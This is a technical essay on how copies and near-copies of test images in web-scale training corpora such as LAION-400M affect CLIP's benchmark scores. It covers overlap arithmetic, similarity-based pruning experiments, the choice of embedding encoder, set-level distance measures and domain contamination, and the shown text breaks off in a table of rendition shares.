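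### Why a small overlap barely moves a score

Let q be the share of test images that have copies in the corpus, A_copy the accuracy on those images and A_clean the accuracy on the rest. The overall accuracy is the weighted average

A_all = q · A_copy + (1 − q) · A_clean

Subtracting A_clean from both sides gives

inflation = A_all − A_clean = q · (A_copy − A_clean)

Suppose a model gets 70% of the clean images right and 90% of the copied ones. With OpenAI's median overlap of 2.2%, the copies inflate its accuracy by 0.022 × 20 = 0.44 points. Even if the model got every copied image right, the inflation would be only 0.66 points.

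Dividing the shift in total accuracy by the overlap gives the difference in accuracy between the copied images and the others. On Birdsnap, a shift of 0.6 points at 12.1% overlap means that CLIP was about 5 points more accurate on the copied images. On Country211, the difference was about 0.9 points. A negligible effect on the total score doesn't mean that the effect on the copied images is negligible, since at 2.2% overlap a shift of 0.1 points corresponds to a difference of 4.5 points.

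A difference in accuracy between the copied images and the rest of a test set is hard to detect when few images are copied. A test set of 10,000 images with 2.2% overlap has 220 copied images. If accuracy on those is 70%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a real difference of 4 or 5 points could easily be mistaken for chance.

There is also the problem of the black frames. Suppose we could train the same model without the copies, and let A′_copy be its accuracy on the images that had been copied. If its accuracy on the clean images stays the same, the measured inflation splits into two parts:

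inflation = q · (A_copy − A′_copy) + q · (A′_copy − A_clean)

The measured inflation reflects both the benefit of training on the copies and how easy the copied images were anyway. If accuracy on the copied images would otherwise be 10 points lower than on the rest, and training on the copies raises it by 10 points, the measured inflation is zero even though the copies helped.

Retraining without the copies would separate the two. Radford and colleagues cite work on large image classifiers by Kolesnikov and colleagues, who compared removing duplicates before training with analysing them afterwards and found little difference between the results.

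### Near-duplicates in LAION-400M and ImageNet

OpenAI has not released its corpus, but anyone can search LAION-400M. Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched it for near-duplicates of images from six common test sets, then ran the same search on ImageNet's training images. The table shows the number of test images with at least one near-duplicate.

| Test set | Images | Near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set | Near-duplicates in LAION-400M |
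|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 1,336 (2.7%) | 70 (0.1%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 (0.04%) | 1,553 (3.1%) |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 (0.3%) | 297 (1.0%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 (0.1%) | 5 (0.1%) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | 24 (0.2%) |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

ImageNet-Sketch has about 86 times as many near-duplicates in LAION-400M as in ImageNet's training set. ImageNet's validation set, however, has 19 times as many near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set as in LAION-400M. So contamination also affects the older classifiers trained on ImageNet, and on the standard ImageNet validation set it favours them over web-scale models.

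Copies of test images seem to explain little of CLIP's high score on sketches. A small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scored 49.4% on ImageNet-Sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that accuracy reached up to 69% on sketches with almost identical images in the corpus. If 3.1% of the test images have copies and the model gets 69% of those right, its accuracy on the others is about 48.8%, so the copies raise its score by about 0.6 points. Even if it got every copied sketch right, they would raise its score by only 1.6 points. OpenAI's best zero-shot model beat the ImageNet classifier Noisy Student on this test by 12.6 points. OpenAI's model was trained on a different corpus, but copies would have to be far more common there to account for its lead.

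The counts are uncertain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted two images as near-duplicates if they were less than 0.05 apart in CLIP's embedding space, and CLIP is poor at detecting copies. Some of the 1,553 near-duplicates may be different sketches of the same thing, and the search may have missed heavily edited copies. If it missed half of all copies, the true share would be 6.1% and the most that copies could add would rise to about 3.3 points.

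ObjectNet is the clearest case. Zero-shot CLIP beat Noisy Student on it by 3.8 points, even though neither OpenAI's search nor this one found copies of any of its images.

### Removing test images before training

Gadre and colleagues removed copies of test images from the training data, an approach OpenAI had rejected. DataComp is a competition with a fixed set of 38 tests, so they knew in advance which images to remove. They used the ISC21 winner to compare all 16.8 billion images they had downloaded with the test images, and discarded every image whose similarity to a test image exceeded 0.604169. The tests include ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. In a separate track, competitors could bring their own training data, provided it didn't overlap with the tests.

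The detector flagged about 2.8% of the downloads, or roughly 470 million images. The test sets contain about 700,000 images, so it flagged about 670 images for every test image. A few popular pictures may account for many of these, but a large share are probably lookalikes rather than copies.

A later audit supports this suspicion. In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP-like model on about 27 million web images. They then searched that corpus for images from six retrieval benchmarks, using DataComp's detector and threshold. The search returned 1,195 candidate pairs. They checked these pairs by hand and found that only 15 of the 25,417 test images had been copied.

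So only about 1% of the flagged pairs led to a confirmed copy, although the same detector at the same threshold had reached a precision of 90% on the challenge's images. Much of the gap could simply reflect how rare copies were. If π is the share of test images that really have copies, r the recall and f the share of uncopied images that the detector wrongly flags, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

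A detector with r = 0.8 and f = 0.05 flags 80% of the test images that have copies in the training data and 5% of those that don't. If half of the test images have copies, 94% of the flagged images are real matches. If only one in a thousand has a copy, that share falls to 1.6%, because false matches far outnumber real ones. A raw count of flagged images can therefore greatly overstate contamination when copies are rare.

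False matches matter less when the aim is to remove copies, because losing some harmless images from a pool of billions has little effect. DataComp-1B is a subset of the cleaned pool, so copies can't explain much of the high ImageNet score of the model trained on it unless the detector missed a great many. The removal doesn't cover test sets outside DataComp's list, so a new benchmark needs its own search for copies.

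### Other recent audits

Woo and colleagues also removed the 15 copied images and retested three models. They measured how often a model ranked the correct image or caption first, and the average changed by at most 0.02 points for each model. Their own model's average rose slightly, which can happen in retrieval tests because removing an image also removes a possible wrong answer to other queries.

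In *ViCLIP-OT*, Tran, Nguyen and Pham (2026) found far more overlap in a much smaller corpus. They trained a Vietnamese image-text model on 9,088 images from the UIT-OpenViIC dataset and planned to test it on another Vietnamese dataset, KTVIC. Using SSCD with a threshold of 0.8, they matched 401 of KTVIC's 558 test images (72%) to training images. That left only 157, so they added the unmatched images from KTVIC's training set to make the test set large enough. The same search found no matches for Crossmodal-3600, a set of photographs from many parts of the world.

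Their corpus is about 44,000 times smaller than LAION-400M, so overlap depends on more than size. Two datasets about daily life in one country may easily draw on the same pictures. With 72% overlap, the inflation formula gives a very different result. If a classifier were 10 points more accurate on copied images, the overlap would raise its score by 7.2 points.

*FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 200 public datasets into a corpus of 17 million images for training models that answer questions about pictures. Wiedmann and colleagues used SSCD to compare the corpus with 66 benchmarks, with a strict threshold of 0.95 to avoid false matches. The overlap was concentrated in a few benchmarks and a few parts of the corpus, and was lower than in the comparable open datasets they checked. They left the flagged images in the released corpus because a match doesn't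 prove that an image is a copy, although the paper's abstract describes the corpus as decontaminated. Anyone who wants a clean test has to remove those images before training on FineVision.

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) looked for overlap within and between seven popular datasets, covering 20 splits. It found leakage in every dataset and concluded that even subtle cases make evaluations less reliable. This is compatible with OpenAI's small numbers, because almost any large test set will have a few copies, and their effect on the score depends on how many there are and how much they help.

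### Copied captions and labels

CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions, so the effect of a copied test image depends on its caption in the training data. Suppose a test photograph of a dalmatian is also in the training data. If its caption there is "our dalmatian Max", training moves the image's embedding towards that of a text containing the correct label. The model would learn nothing about the breed from a caption like "IMG_2034".

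The image detectors described above ignore this difference because they never look at the text. Radford and colleagues thought it might explain the Country211 result. When they read the captions of the copied photographs, many didn't mention where the picture was taken, which is what the model has to predict.

By contrast, copies of ImageNet-Sketch images in a web corpus are likely to have captions that name the class. The images came from Google searches for the class names, and image search relies partly on the text around a picture.

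An audit could measure this by checking whether each copy's caption contains the class name or a synonym. The inflation then has two terms, one for copies with the label and one for copies without it:

inflation = q_label · (A_label − A_clean) + q_none · (A_none − A_clean)

Suppose 1% of test images have labelled copies in the training data, and the model is 30 points more accurate on them than on clean images. Suppose 2% have unlabelled copies, and the model is 3 points more accurate on those. The labelled copies raise measured accuracy by 0.30 points and the unlabelled copies by 0.06, although twice as many test images have unlabelled copies.

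In retrieval tests the captions are the answers, so copied captions matter too. Abbas and colleagues describe how builders of language-model corpora find copied text with MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two documents share. But image captions are often so short that they match by chance. Thousands of people could write "a dog on the beach" about different dogs, so a text match is strong evidence of copying only if the caption is long or the image matches as well. An image can also be copied without its caption. Woo and colleagues trained on captions written by AI models, so their 15 copied images wouldn't normally have come with the benchmarks' own text.

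### What a clean result shows

An audit that finds nothing shows only that a particular detector, at a particular threshold, found no copies in the files it searched. Those may not be the files the model was trained on, because LAION distributes links to images and many of the links have stopped working. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could download 377 million images from LAION-400M, while Abbas and colleagues could download only 233 million. An audit cannot find copies among images that could not be downloaded. It also cannot find copies that the detector misses, although auditors can estimate how often this happens by planting edited test images in the corpus.

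Even a perfect search for copies would miss training images that are merely similar to the test images. For DataComp, Gadre and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the ImageNet test images from their pool, but they also used image embeddings to select training images that resembled ImageNet's. The resulting corpus may contain hardly any copies of the test images and still have an unusually large number of images like them. Detecting this requires a graded measure, such as the similarity between each test image and its nearest neighbour in the corpus.

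## Similarity between test images and their nearest training images

LAION-400M may contain many line drawings of hens even if it has no copy of a particular test sketch of a hen. Nearest-neighbour similarity measures how closely the most similar training image resembles that sketch.

### Nearest-neighbour similarity and the similarity gap

Write tᵢ for a test image and D for a training corpus. The nearest-neighbour similarity of tᵢ is

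sᵢ(D) = max over x in D of s(tᵢ, x)

where s(tᵢ, x) is the cosine of the two images' embeddings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues collect these values for a whole test set T and call the result the similarity gap:

S(D, T) = { sᵢ(D) : tᵢ in T }

The similarity gap is a list of numbers, one per test image, each giving that image's similarity to its nearest training image. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 values for LAION-400M and another 50,889 for ImageNet's training set, which allows a sketch-by-sketch comparison of the two training sets. For 97.9% of the sketches, the nearest image in LAION-400M is closer than the nearest one in ImageNet's training set. The same is true of only 16.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs.

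Because sᵢ is a maximum, adding images to a corpus can raise sᵢ but never lower it. Suppose one web image in 10 million has a similarity of at least 0.8 to a certain sketch. A random sample of 1.28 million web images, the size of ImageNet's training set, has about a 12% chance of including one. A sample of 400 million would include about 40. A large corpus is therefore closer to almost any test set than a small corpus from the same source. But size can't fully explain the comparison with ImageNet, since LAION-400M is about 300 times as large but is farther from most of the validation photographs.

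### Accuracy rises with similarity

Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted test images by their similarity to the nearest training image and measured the accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. On ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy rose from 35% at a similarity of about 0.38 to 69% at a similarity close to 1. Accuracy also rose with similarity on the other ImageNet test sets, CelebA (celebrity portraits) and Waterbirds (birds on land and water backgrounds).

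This correlation doesn't show that the similar training images caused the higher accuracy, because a drawing's style could affect both. A plain, conventional drawing of a hen probably resembles many drawings on the web and is also easy to recognise, while an eccentric one would have few close neighbours and be hard for any model.

To look for a causal effect, Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the training data. They started from LAION-200M, the 199.8 million images left after they removed duplicates and redundant images from LAION-400M. They gave each training image a score equal to its similarity to the closest test image, then removed 50, 100 or 150 million images in one of three ways:

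- **Near-pruning** removes the images most similar to the test set first.
- **Far-pruning** removes the least similar images first.
- **Random pruning** ignores similarity.

They trained a new CLIP model on each of the resulting corpora. Near-pruning lowered accuracy much faster than random pruning, while far-pruning had little effect until it removed more than half the corpus. The model trained on only the 100 million images closest to ImageNet-Sketch scored 50.2% on that test, compared with 48.6% for the model trained on all of LAION-200M.

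Another possible explanation was that near-pruning removes the best training images in general, such as clear pictures with accurate captions, in which case accuracy should fall on every test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore tried the same models on two sets of digits that look nothing like ImageNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). In several cases the pattern reversed, and near-pruning raised accuracy while far-pruning lowered it. The images that near-pruning removed were useful for ImageNet-like tests in particular.

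However, near-pruning removed at least a quarter of the corpus, far more than the close neighbours of the test images. Pruning against ImageNet-Sketch also lowered accuracy on the other ImageNet test sets. So the results show that a model needs training images relevant to the test, but not how much it depends on very similar ones.

### Matching ImageNet's similarity gap

The main experiment removed far fewer images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (ICLR 2024) wanted a version of LAION that was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. For each test image, they found the nearest ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that was closer to the test image than that.

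Suppose the test image is a sketch of a hen, its nearest neighbour in ImageNet has a similarity of 0.55, and LAION contains three relevant images (the numbers are invented).

| Training image | Similarity to the test sketch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LAION: photograph of a hen | 0.48 | Kept |
| ImageNet: nearest image | 0.55 | Sets the cut-off |
| LAION: drawing of a hen in another pose | 0.62 | Removed |
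| LAION: nearly identical sketch | 0.91 | Removed |

Pruning lowers the sketch's nearest-neighbour similarity to LAION from 0.91 to 0.48, which is below its similarity of 0.55 to ImageNet's training images. To make the two equal, the researchers added those training images to the pruned corpus, each captioned "a photo of a" plus the class name. This raised the sketch's similarity to the pruned corpus to exactly 0.55.

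A LAION image's similarity to each test image has to be below that test image's cut-off. The photograph of the hen would also have to be removed if it had a similarity of 0.70 to another sketch whose cut-off was 0.60.

The researchers pruned the corpus separately for each of six test sets and trained a CLIP model from scratch each time. The second column of the table shows how many test images had a closer neighbour in LAION-400M than in ImageNet. The last two columns show accuracy on that row's test set.

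| Test set | Closer to LAION-400M | Training images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 97.9% | 8,342,783 | 50.21% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet-R | 87.9% | 5,735,749 | 72.90% | 69.48% |
| ObjectNet | 63.2% | 266,025 | 43.99% | 43.73% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.4% | 138,852 | 23.33% | 22.99% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 39.0% | 274,325 | 59.70% | 59.84% |
| ImageNet validation set | 16.8% | 377,340 | 68.66% | 68.62% |

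Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed about 4% of the corpus and lowered accuracy on that test set by 5.4 points. It also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R to 69.35%, slightly below the accuracy after pruning for ImageNet-R itself. This makes sense because the two sets overlap in style and share some images. Pruning for all six test sets at once removed 12.4 million images and left accuracy at 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 67.9% on ImageNet-R. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the experiment without adding ImageNet to the corpus.

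The other four test sets required little pruning. Most ObjectNet images are closer to LAION than to ImageNet, but usually only slightly, and pruning changed the ObjectNet score by about a quarter of a point. Very similar training images therefore can't explain CLIP's lead over ImageNet-trained models on ObjectNet.

### How much of CLIP's advantage the close neighbours explain

The model pruned for ImageNet-Sketch scored 68.34% on ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues would expect a model with that score to get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, based on the trend line for ImageNet-trained models. The pruned model got 44.78%, an effective robustness of about 31 points. Before pruning, effective robustness was about 36 points. The images closer than ImageNet's nearest neighbours thus account for roughly 5.4 of those 36 points, or 15%.

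This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact position of the trend line. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scored 77.2% on ImageNet but 27.6% on ImageNet-Sketch. The pruned CLIP model was 9 points less accurate than the ResNet on ImageNet but 17 points more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch.

High train-test similarity explains only a small part of CLIP's performance on sketches, if it means that a test image's nearest neighbour in CLIP's training data is closer than its nearest neighbour in ImageNet. The researchers also suggest that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalize better. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the pruned corpus was still much richer in relevant images than ImageNet.

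The reason is that the method matches only the single nearest neighbour. In the example above, the cut-off of 0.55 would remove the drawing at 0.62 but keep any number of drawings at 0.54. LAION might have thousands of images that close where ImageNet has only one. To measure this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted the remaining training images whose similarity to their closest test image exceeded 90% of that test image's cut-off.

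| Test set | Images near the cut-off in pruned LAION | In ImageNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,859,133 | 131,087 | 68 |
| ImageNet-R | 7,376,362 | 121,160 | 61 |
| ObjectNet | 1,558,301 | 52,277 | 30 |
| ImageNet-A | 1,118,150 | 138,975 | 8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,919,398 | 326,517 | 6 |
| ImageNet validation set | 2,344,086 | 531,982 | 4 |

According to the paper's text, the pruned corpora have 5 to 20 times as many of these images as ImageNet, but the ratios calculated from its counts range from about 4 to 68. The ratio is largest for the two rendition sets, where the dispute about similarity matters most. For ImageNet-Sketch, pruning removed 8.3 million images but left more, 8.9 million, just below the cut-off. The researchers expect this large remaining group to strongly influence CLIP's performance.

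One could test this by also matching the number of close neighbours. For each test image, one would count the ImageNet images whose similarity to it is above, say, 90% of the cut-off, then remove LAION images above that level until there were no more of them than ImageNet images. If accuracy on sketches stayed near 45%, the case for generalization would be much stronger. If it fell towards 14%, the original accuracy would have depended mostly on the moderately similar images.

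Pruning also left other renditions in the corpus, so the model could still learn what sketches look like. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that CLIP may combine styles and objects it learned separately. Kempf and colleagues favour this explanation of the pruning result, but say that further analysis would have to rule out other factors. Mayilvahanan and colleagues don't claim to measure CLIP's true out-of-distribution performance, which would require removing the whole style from the corpus.

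### Choosing an embedding

All of these similarities come from a CLIP model, ViT-B/16+. This is a problem for measuring how far test images lie from CLIP's training data. Suppose CLIP models in general fail to recognise a certain sketch as a hen. The model that measures similarity may then place the sketch far from the hens in LAION, and the model under test will misclassify it. Similarity and accuracy would both be low because of the same failure, even if LAION contained many drawings that a person would call similar. This could explain some of the rise from 35% to 69%.

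The score also mixes content and style. For a test image of a hen, a training image with a similarity of 0.6 might be a photograph of the same breed or a sketch of a duck. Long and colleagues' split embedding would address this, but it also comes from CLIP.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked their choice of model against a larger CLIP model, ViT-L-14. They used each model to rank the test images by similarity to their nearest ImageNet image. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical, was 0.87 for ImageNet-Sketch. Across the six test sets, it ranged from 0.80 for ObjectNet to 0.93 for ImageNet-V2 and the validation set.

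This is only mildly reassuring, because two models trained by the same method can miss the same similarities. The check also compares only how the encoders rank the test images, whereas pruning depends on which training images exceed each similarity cut-off. Pruning with two encoders that rank the sketches identically could still remove different LAION images. The researchers say they can't guarantee that they removed every highly similar image.

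An encoder trained without captions would be a more independent check. The best-known family is DINO, which learns from images alone by comparing altered versions of the same picture. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model and a DINO model with the same architecture on the same 10 million images from DataComp. With a simple classifier on top, CLIP reached 65.8% accuracy on ImageNet and DINO reached 66.4%. They then looked for pairs of images with a similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other.

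The pairs that scored as similar only with CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or the same written text, sometimes in different styles. Those that scored as similar only with DINO tended to share colours and visual style. In a small follow-up with pictures of different letters and digits, the average similarity between pictures was 0.713 for CLIP and 0.877 for DINO, so CLIP separated the symbols more. DINO separated abstract patterns such as grids and dots slightly more, with an average similarity of 0.478 against 0.497 for CLIP. The examples of image pairs are more persuasive than these averages.

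CLIP may be a better choice than DINO for finding training images in the same style as a test set. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that the released CLIP models matched images by style better than the released DINO models did. They took 20,000 DomainNet images as queries and looked up each one's nearest neighbour among about 207,000 others. The two groups showed different kinds of object, so a match on the object alone wouldn't help. In a second test, on WikiArt paintings, a match had to be by the same artist. The table gives the share of queries whose nearest neighbour had the right style.

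| Encoder | DomainNet | WikiArt |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 73.7% | 52.2% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 69.4% | 44.0% |
| SSCD (copy detector) | 67.6% | 36.0% |
| Dedicated style encoder | 78.3% | 56.2% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 0.09% |

The two studies are compatible because only Liu and colleagues trained both models on the same data. The released CLIP model was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, including many artworks, while the original DINO was trained on ImageNet's photographs. An encoder's training data can therefore matter as much as its training method. Even CLIP's nearest neighbour had the wrong style for about a quarter of the DomainNet queries. The dedicated encoder did best, but Somepalli and colleagues made it by fine-tuning CLIP on images from LAION, so it isn't independent of CLIP either.

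*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) presents an image similarity measure tuned to match human judgement. The researchers generated each set of three images from a single prompt and asked people which of two was more like the third. They kept the 20,019 sets that at least six people had judged unanimously. The measure matched people's choices in 96.2% of the test cases, compared with about 90% for DINO. DreamSim gives most weight to foreground objects but also takes account of colour and layout.

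DreamSim is attractive for finding lookalikes, but it combines features from DINO, OpenAI's CLIP and an open version of CLIP, so it can inherit their errors. It was trained on human judgements of sets of three images, all from the same category, so those judgements don't show whether a sketch of a hen is closer to a photograph of a hen or to a sketch of a duck.

SSCD has a narrower use because it detects copies. Two images with a low SSCD score may still share a subject or a style.

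The choice of encoder can change which images are rated as most similar. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) shows groups of related images, taken from collections of animal and human faces, that DINOv2 separated clearly from random images, while CLIP rated some random images as closer than members of the group. The paper's method searches for groups on which two encoders disagree, so these examples don't show how often encoders disagree.

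*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) makes a more systematic comparison, ranking six ways of adding environmental conditions to pictures by the average distance of their results from a reference in embedding space. With CLIP embeddings, OpenAI's image model came first (46.5) and Qwen's second (53.7). With DINOv3, Qwen's came first (85.4) and OpenAI's second (96.8). The other four methods kept their ranks, so changing the encoder reversed a small difference but not the larger ones.

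It would be sensible to audit a CLIP test set with at least one CLIP encoder and one encoder trained without captions. A pruning experiment could then remove an image if its similarity is above the cut-off set for either encoder. This would remove more images than necessary, but if accuracy stayed high, it would be harder to attribute that to similar images the measure had missed.

### What counts as close

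No fixed similarity threshold separates distant test images from close ones, because the values depend on the encoder, as the averages for letters and digits show, and on the size of the corpus. Matching ImageNet's gap gives each test image its own threshold, but the choice of ImageNet is arbitrary. If ImageNet contains a near-duplicate of a test image, one can stay in LAION too.

An approximate search may return the second- or tenth-nearest training image instead of the nearest, which can only make sᵢ too low. Missing training files have the same effect if the nearest image is among them. Both errors make the test set look more distant from the training data than it is.

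Calibrating a similarity or distance against two known cases is one way to make it meaningful. *Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) does this for a training set that teaches vision-language models to infer a rule from example images. The training images come from five artificial sources, including polygon puzzles, coloured grids and CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple objects. The researchers wanted to show that better scores on their benchmarks didn't come from training on nearly the same pictures.

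They embedded all the images with SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, and measured the distance between the centroids, or average embeddings, of two sets of images. For each training source they defined two anchors:

- **The floor** is the distance from the training images to held-out images from the same source.
- **The ceiling** is the distance from the training images to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

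A benchmark at distance d then has the calibrated distance

c = 100% × (d − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0% means the benchmark is as close to the training images as new images from the training source are, and 100% means it is as far away as ordinary photographs. The benchmarks that Shabtay and colleagues kept scored 70% to 170% relative to their nearest training source. Two tasks based on CLEVR scored only 8%, and 93% of their images had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to some training image, so the researchers excluded them.

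A benchmark at 70% is closer to the training images than everyday photographs are, so the lower end of the range isn't extreme. The calibration also covers only the new training set, so it doesn't measure how far the benchmarks are from the web data the vision-language models learned from earlier.

The same method works with nearest-neighbour similarity, except that the floor is now the higher number. Suppose held-out images from the corpus have an average nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.85, unrelated images 0.35, and the test set 0.60. The test set's calibrated distance is then (0.85 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.35) = 50%. All three values need the same encoder, search and corpus, so any change in corpus size affects all three.

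This is harder to apply to LAION than to artificial puzzles. To estimate the floor, an auditor could set aside a random sample of LAION and search the rest for the image most similar to each one. But web images recur so often that many of the sampled images would have copies elsewhere in the corpus. The auditor should remove duplicates first, or the floor will reflect how similar copies are to each other, instead of how similar new images of a familiar kind are to the training data.

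Choosing images for the ceiling is harder. COCO photographs are unrelated to polygon puzzles, but LAION is full of such photographs, so they would be near the floor. Random textures would be much farther away, perhaps so far that every set of recognisable pictures would seem close by comparison. An audit of a web corpus can still report a calibrated distance, but readers need to know which images define 100%.

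### Distances between whole sets

Another approach is to calculate a single distance between the test set and the training corpus. Two common measures come from research on image generators, where people use them to compare generated images with real ones.

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) embeds both sets with Inception, an older image classifier, and summarises each set by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the embeddings spread out. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, give the formula as

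FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

The first term compares the centres of the two sets and the second compares their spreads. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is 0 when the means and covariances are identical.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't reduce the sets to a mean and a covariance. It uses a kernel k(z, z′), a function that is usually large for embeddings that are close together and small for those far apart. *AtteConDA* (2026) gives an estimate for N images with embeddings zᵢ and M images with embeddings wⱼ, which in words is

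MMD² = average k within the first set + average k within the second set − 2 × average k between the sets

The within-set averages exclude each image's similarity to itself. If the two sets come from the same distribution, images are on average as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero.

*M3-Score* (2026) describes two widely used versions of MMD, KID and CMMD. KID uses Inception embeddings and is more reliable than FID for small samples. CMMD uses CLIP embeddings and a Gaussian kernel, and agrees with human judgements of image quality more consistently than FID. When testing CLIP, however, CMMD has the same problem as any other measure based on CLIP's embeddings.

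These distances are useful for showing that two collections differ as a whole, but they can hide close neighbours. Even an average of nearest-neighbour similarities can hide them. The average is 0.46 if all 100 images in a test set have a similarity of 0.46, and also if 10 are exact copies with a similarity of 1.00 and the other 90 have a similarity of 0.40.

A one-dimensional example shows the same problem with FID. With a single embedding coordinate, the formula becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. If the training images have mean 0 and the test images have mean 10, both with standard deviation 1, the FID is 100. Replacing a tenth of the test images with a representative sample of training images lowers the test set's mean to 9 and raises its standard deviation to √10 ≈ 3.16, so the FID becomes 81 + 4.7 ≈ 86. The two sets still look far apart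 by FID, although one test image in ten is a copy of a training image.

MMD is even less sensitive to copies when the corpus is large. Suppose every test image has exactly one copy among 400 million training images, and the kernel's highest value is 1. Each test image forms 400 million pairs with training images, and only one of those pairs contains its copy. The copies therefore contribute at most 1/400,000,000 to the average kernel value between the sets, so they would barely change MMD even though sample contamination would be 100%.

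A small distance is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the test images are copies of training images or that they are unseen images of a familiar kind. Jiralerspong and colleagues describe a "copycat" generator that only outputs its training images. It has an FID of 0 when compared with the training set, and it still beats the best real generators when compared with separate test images. But new photographs from the same source as the training images would also have a low FID. In *Exposing Flaws of Generative Model Evaluation Metrics*, Stein and colleagues similarly concluded that none of the existing measures for generators could separate memorisation from other problems, such as a lack of variety in the output.

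Shabtay and colleagues reported both the average similarity and the share of images with a similarity above 0.95. A description of a CLIP test set needs at least these two figures, and preferably the whole distribution of nearest-neighbour similarities and the closest pairs of images. If most test images are distant from the training data but a tenth have close neighbours in it, the test set's makers can remove that tenth or report accuracy on it separately.

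## Styles shared by the training and test images

Suppose a test set contains a pencil sketch of a dalmatian. A similarity search might find a copy of it in the training corpus, along with a few dozen other sketches of spotted dogs, and one could delete them all. The corpus would still contain sketches of cats, teapots and thousands of other things, so a model trained on it could learn how a few pencil lines represent a solid object.

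Mayilvahanan and colleagues use the term domain contamination when the training corpus contains images from the test set's domain, even if it contains no copies of the test images. A domain here is a group of images that share a style or way of being produced. Pruning by similarity removes only the images in a domain that are close to the test images. Removing the whole domain requires deciding whether each image in the corpus belongs to it.

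Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not attempt this in their pruning study because they thought it would take a nearly perfect classifier and weren't sure where a domain such as "sketches" ends. Largely the same team then tried it in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, with a broader domain and a written rule for what it includes.

### Sorting LAION into photographs and renditions

The researchers started from LAION-200M, the deduplicated version of LAION-400M, and sorted its images into natural images, which preserve fine texture, and renditions, whose textures are flat or simplified. Texture matters more than how the image was made, so a high-quality computer render counts as natural, as does a photograph with a watermark. A photograph counts as a rendition if editing has removed most of its texture.

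A third class, "ambiguous", covers images with elements of both, such as collages, and images with elements of neither, such as pages of text. The rule is still vague in places. Blurry pictures with "significant loss in texture information" count as renditions, while those with "little texture information preserved" count as ambiguous, and these two descriptions are hard to tell apart.

One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION images by correcting a rough classifier's suggestions, which took about four seconds per image. The team also labelled 1,000 images from each of 12 ImageNet and DomainNet test sets. Two more researchers relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority label agreed with the original 93% of the time.

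The team used 13,000 of the LAION labels to train classifiers, 3,000 to set their thresholds and 3,000 to test them. They compared four methods, all built on a CLIP model trained on two billion image-text pairs from LAION, and kept two.

To find photographs, they fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder as a classifier, adding a new output layer and training the whole network to sort images into the three classes.

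To find renditions, they used a density-ratio classifier, a method from Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. It is hard to estimate how probable an image is under one distribution, but much easier to estimate how much more probable it is under one distribution than under another. Train a classifier on equal numbers of images from a reference set and a shifted set, and let c(x) be the probability it gives that image x came from the reference set. If those probabilities are well calibrated, then

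p_ref(x) / p_shift(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

If the classifier assigns a 90% probability that an image came from the reference set, the image's ratio is 9. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treated images with a ratio below 0.2 as outside the reference distribution, because such images are more than five times as likely under the shifted distribution as under the reference distribution.

For their final corpora, Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised each classifier's threshold until 98% of its selections from the validation set were correct. As a result, the photograph classifier found only 41% of the photographs in that set, and the rendition classifier found only 35% of the renditions.

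They accepted the loss because LAION is so large. The photographs became LAION-Natural, with 57 million pairs, and the renditions became LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They left out the other 127 million images, which neither classifier had labeled with confidence or on which the two disagreed.

They filtered the test sets in the same way. The cleaned ImageNet-Sketch has 34,564 of the original 50,889 images, and the cleaned ImageNet-R has 15,847 of 30,000.

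### How many renditions the corpora contain

The table shows the share of each corpus that the classifiers identified as renditions, at the strict thresholds and at the default ones.

| Corpus | Strict | Default |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 7.9% | 13.9% |
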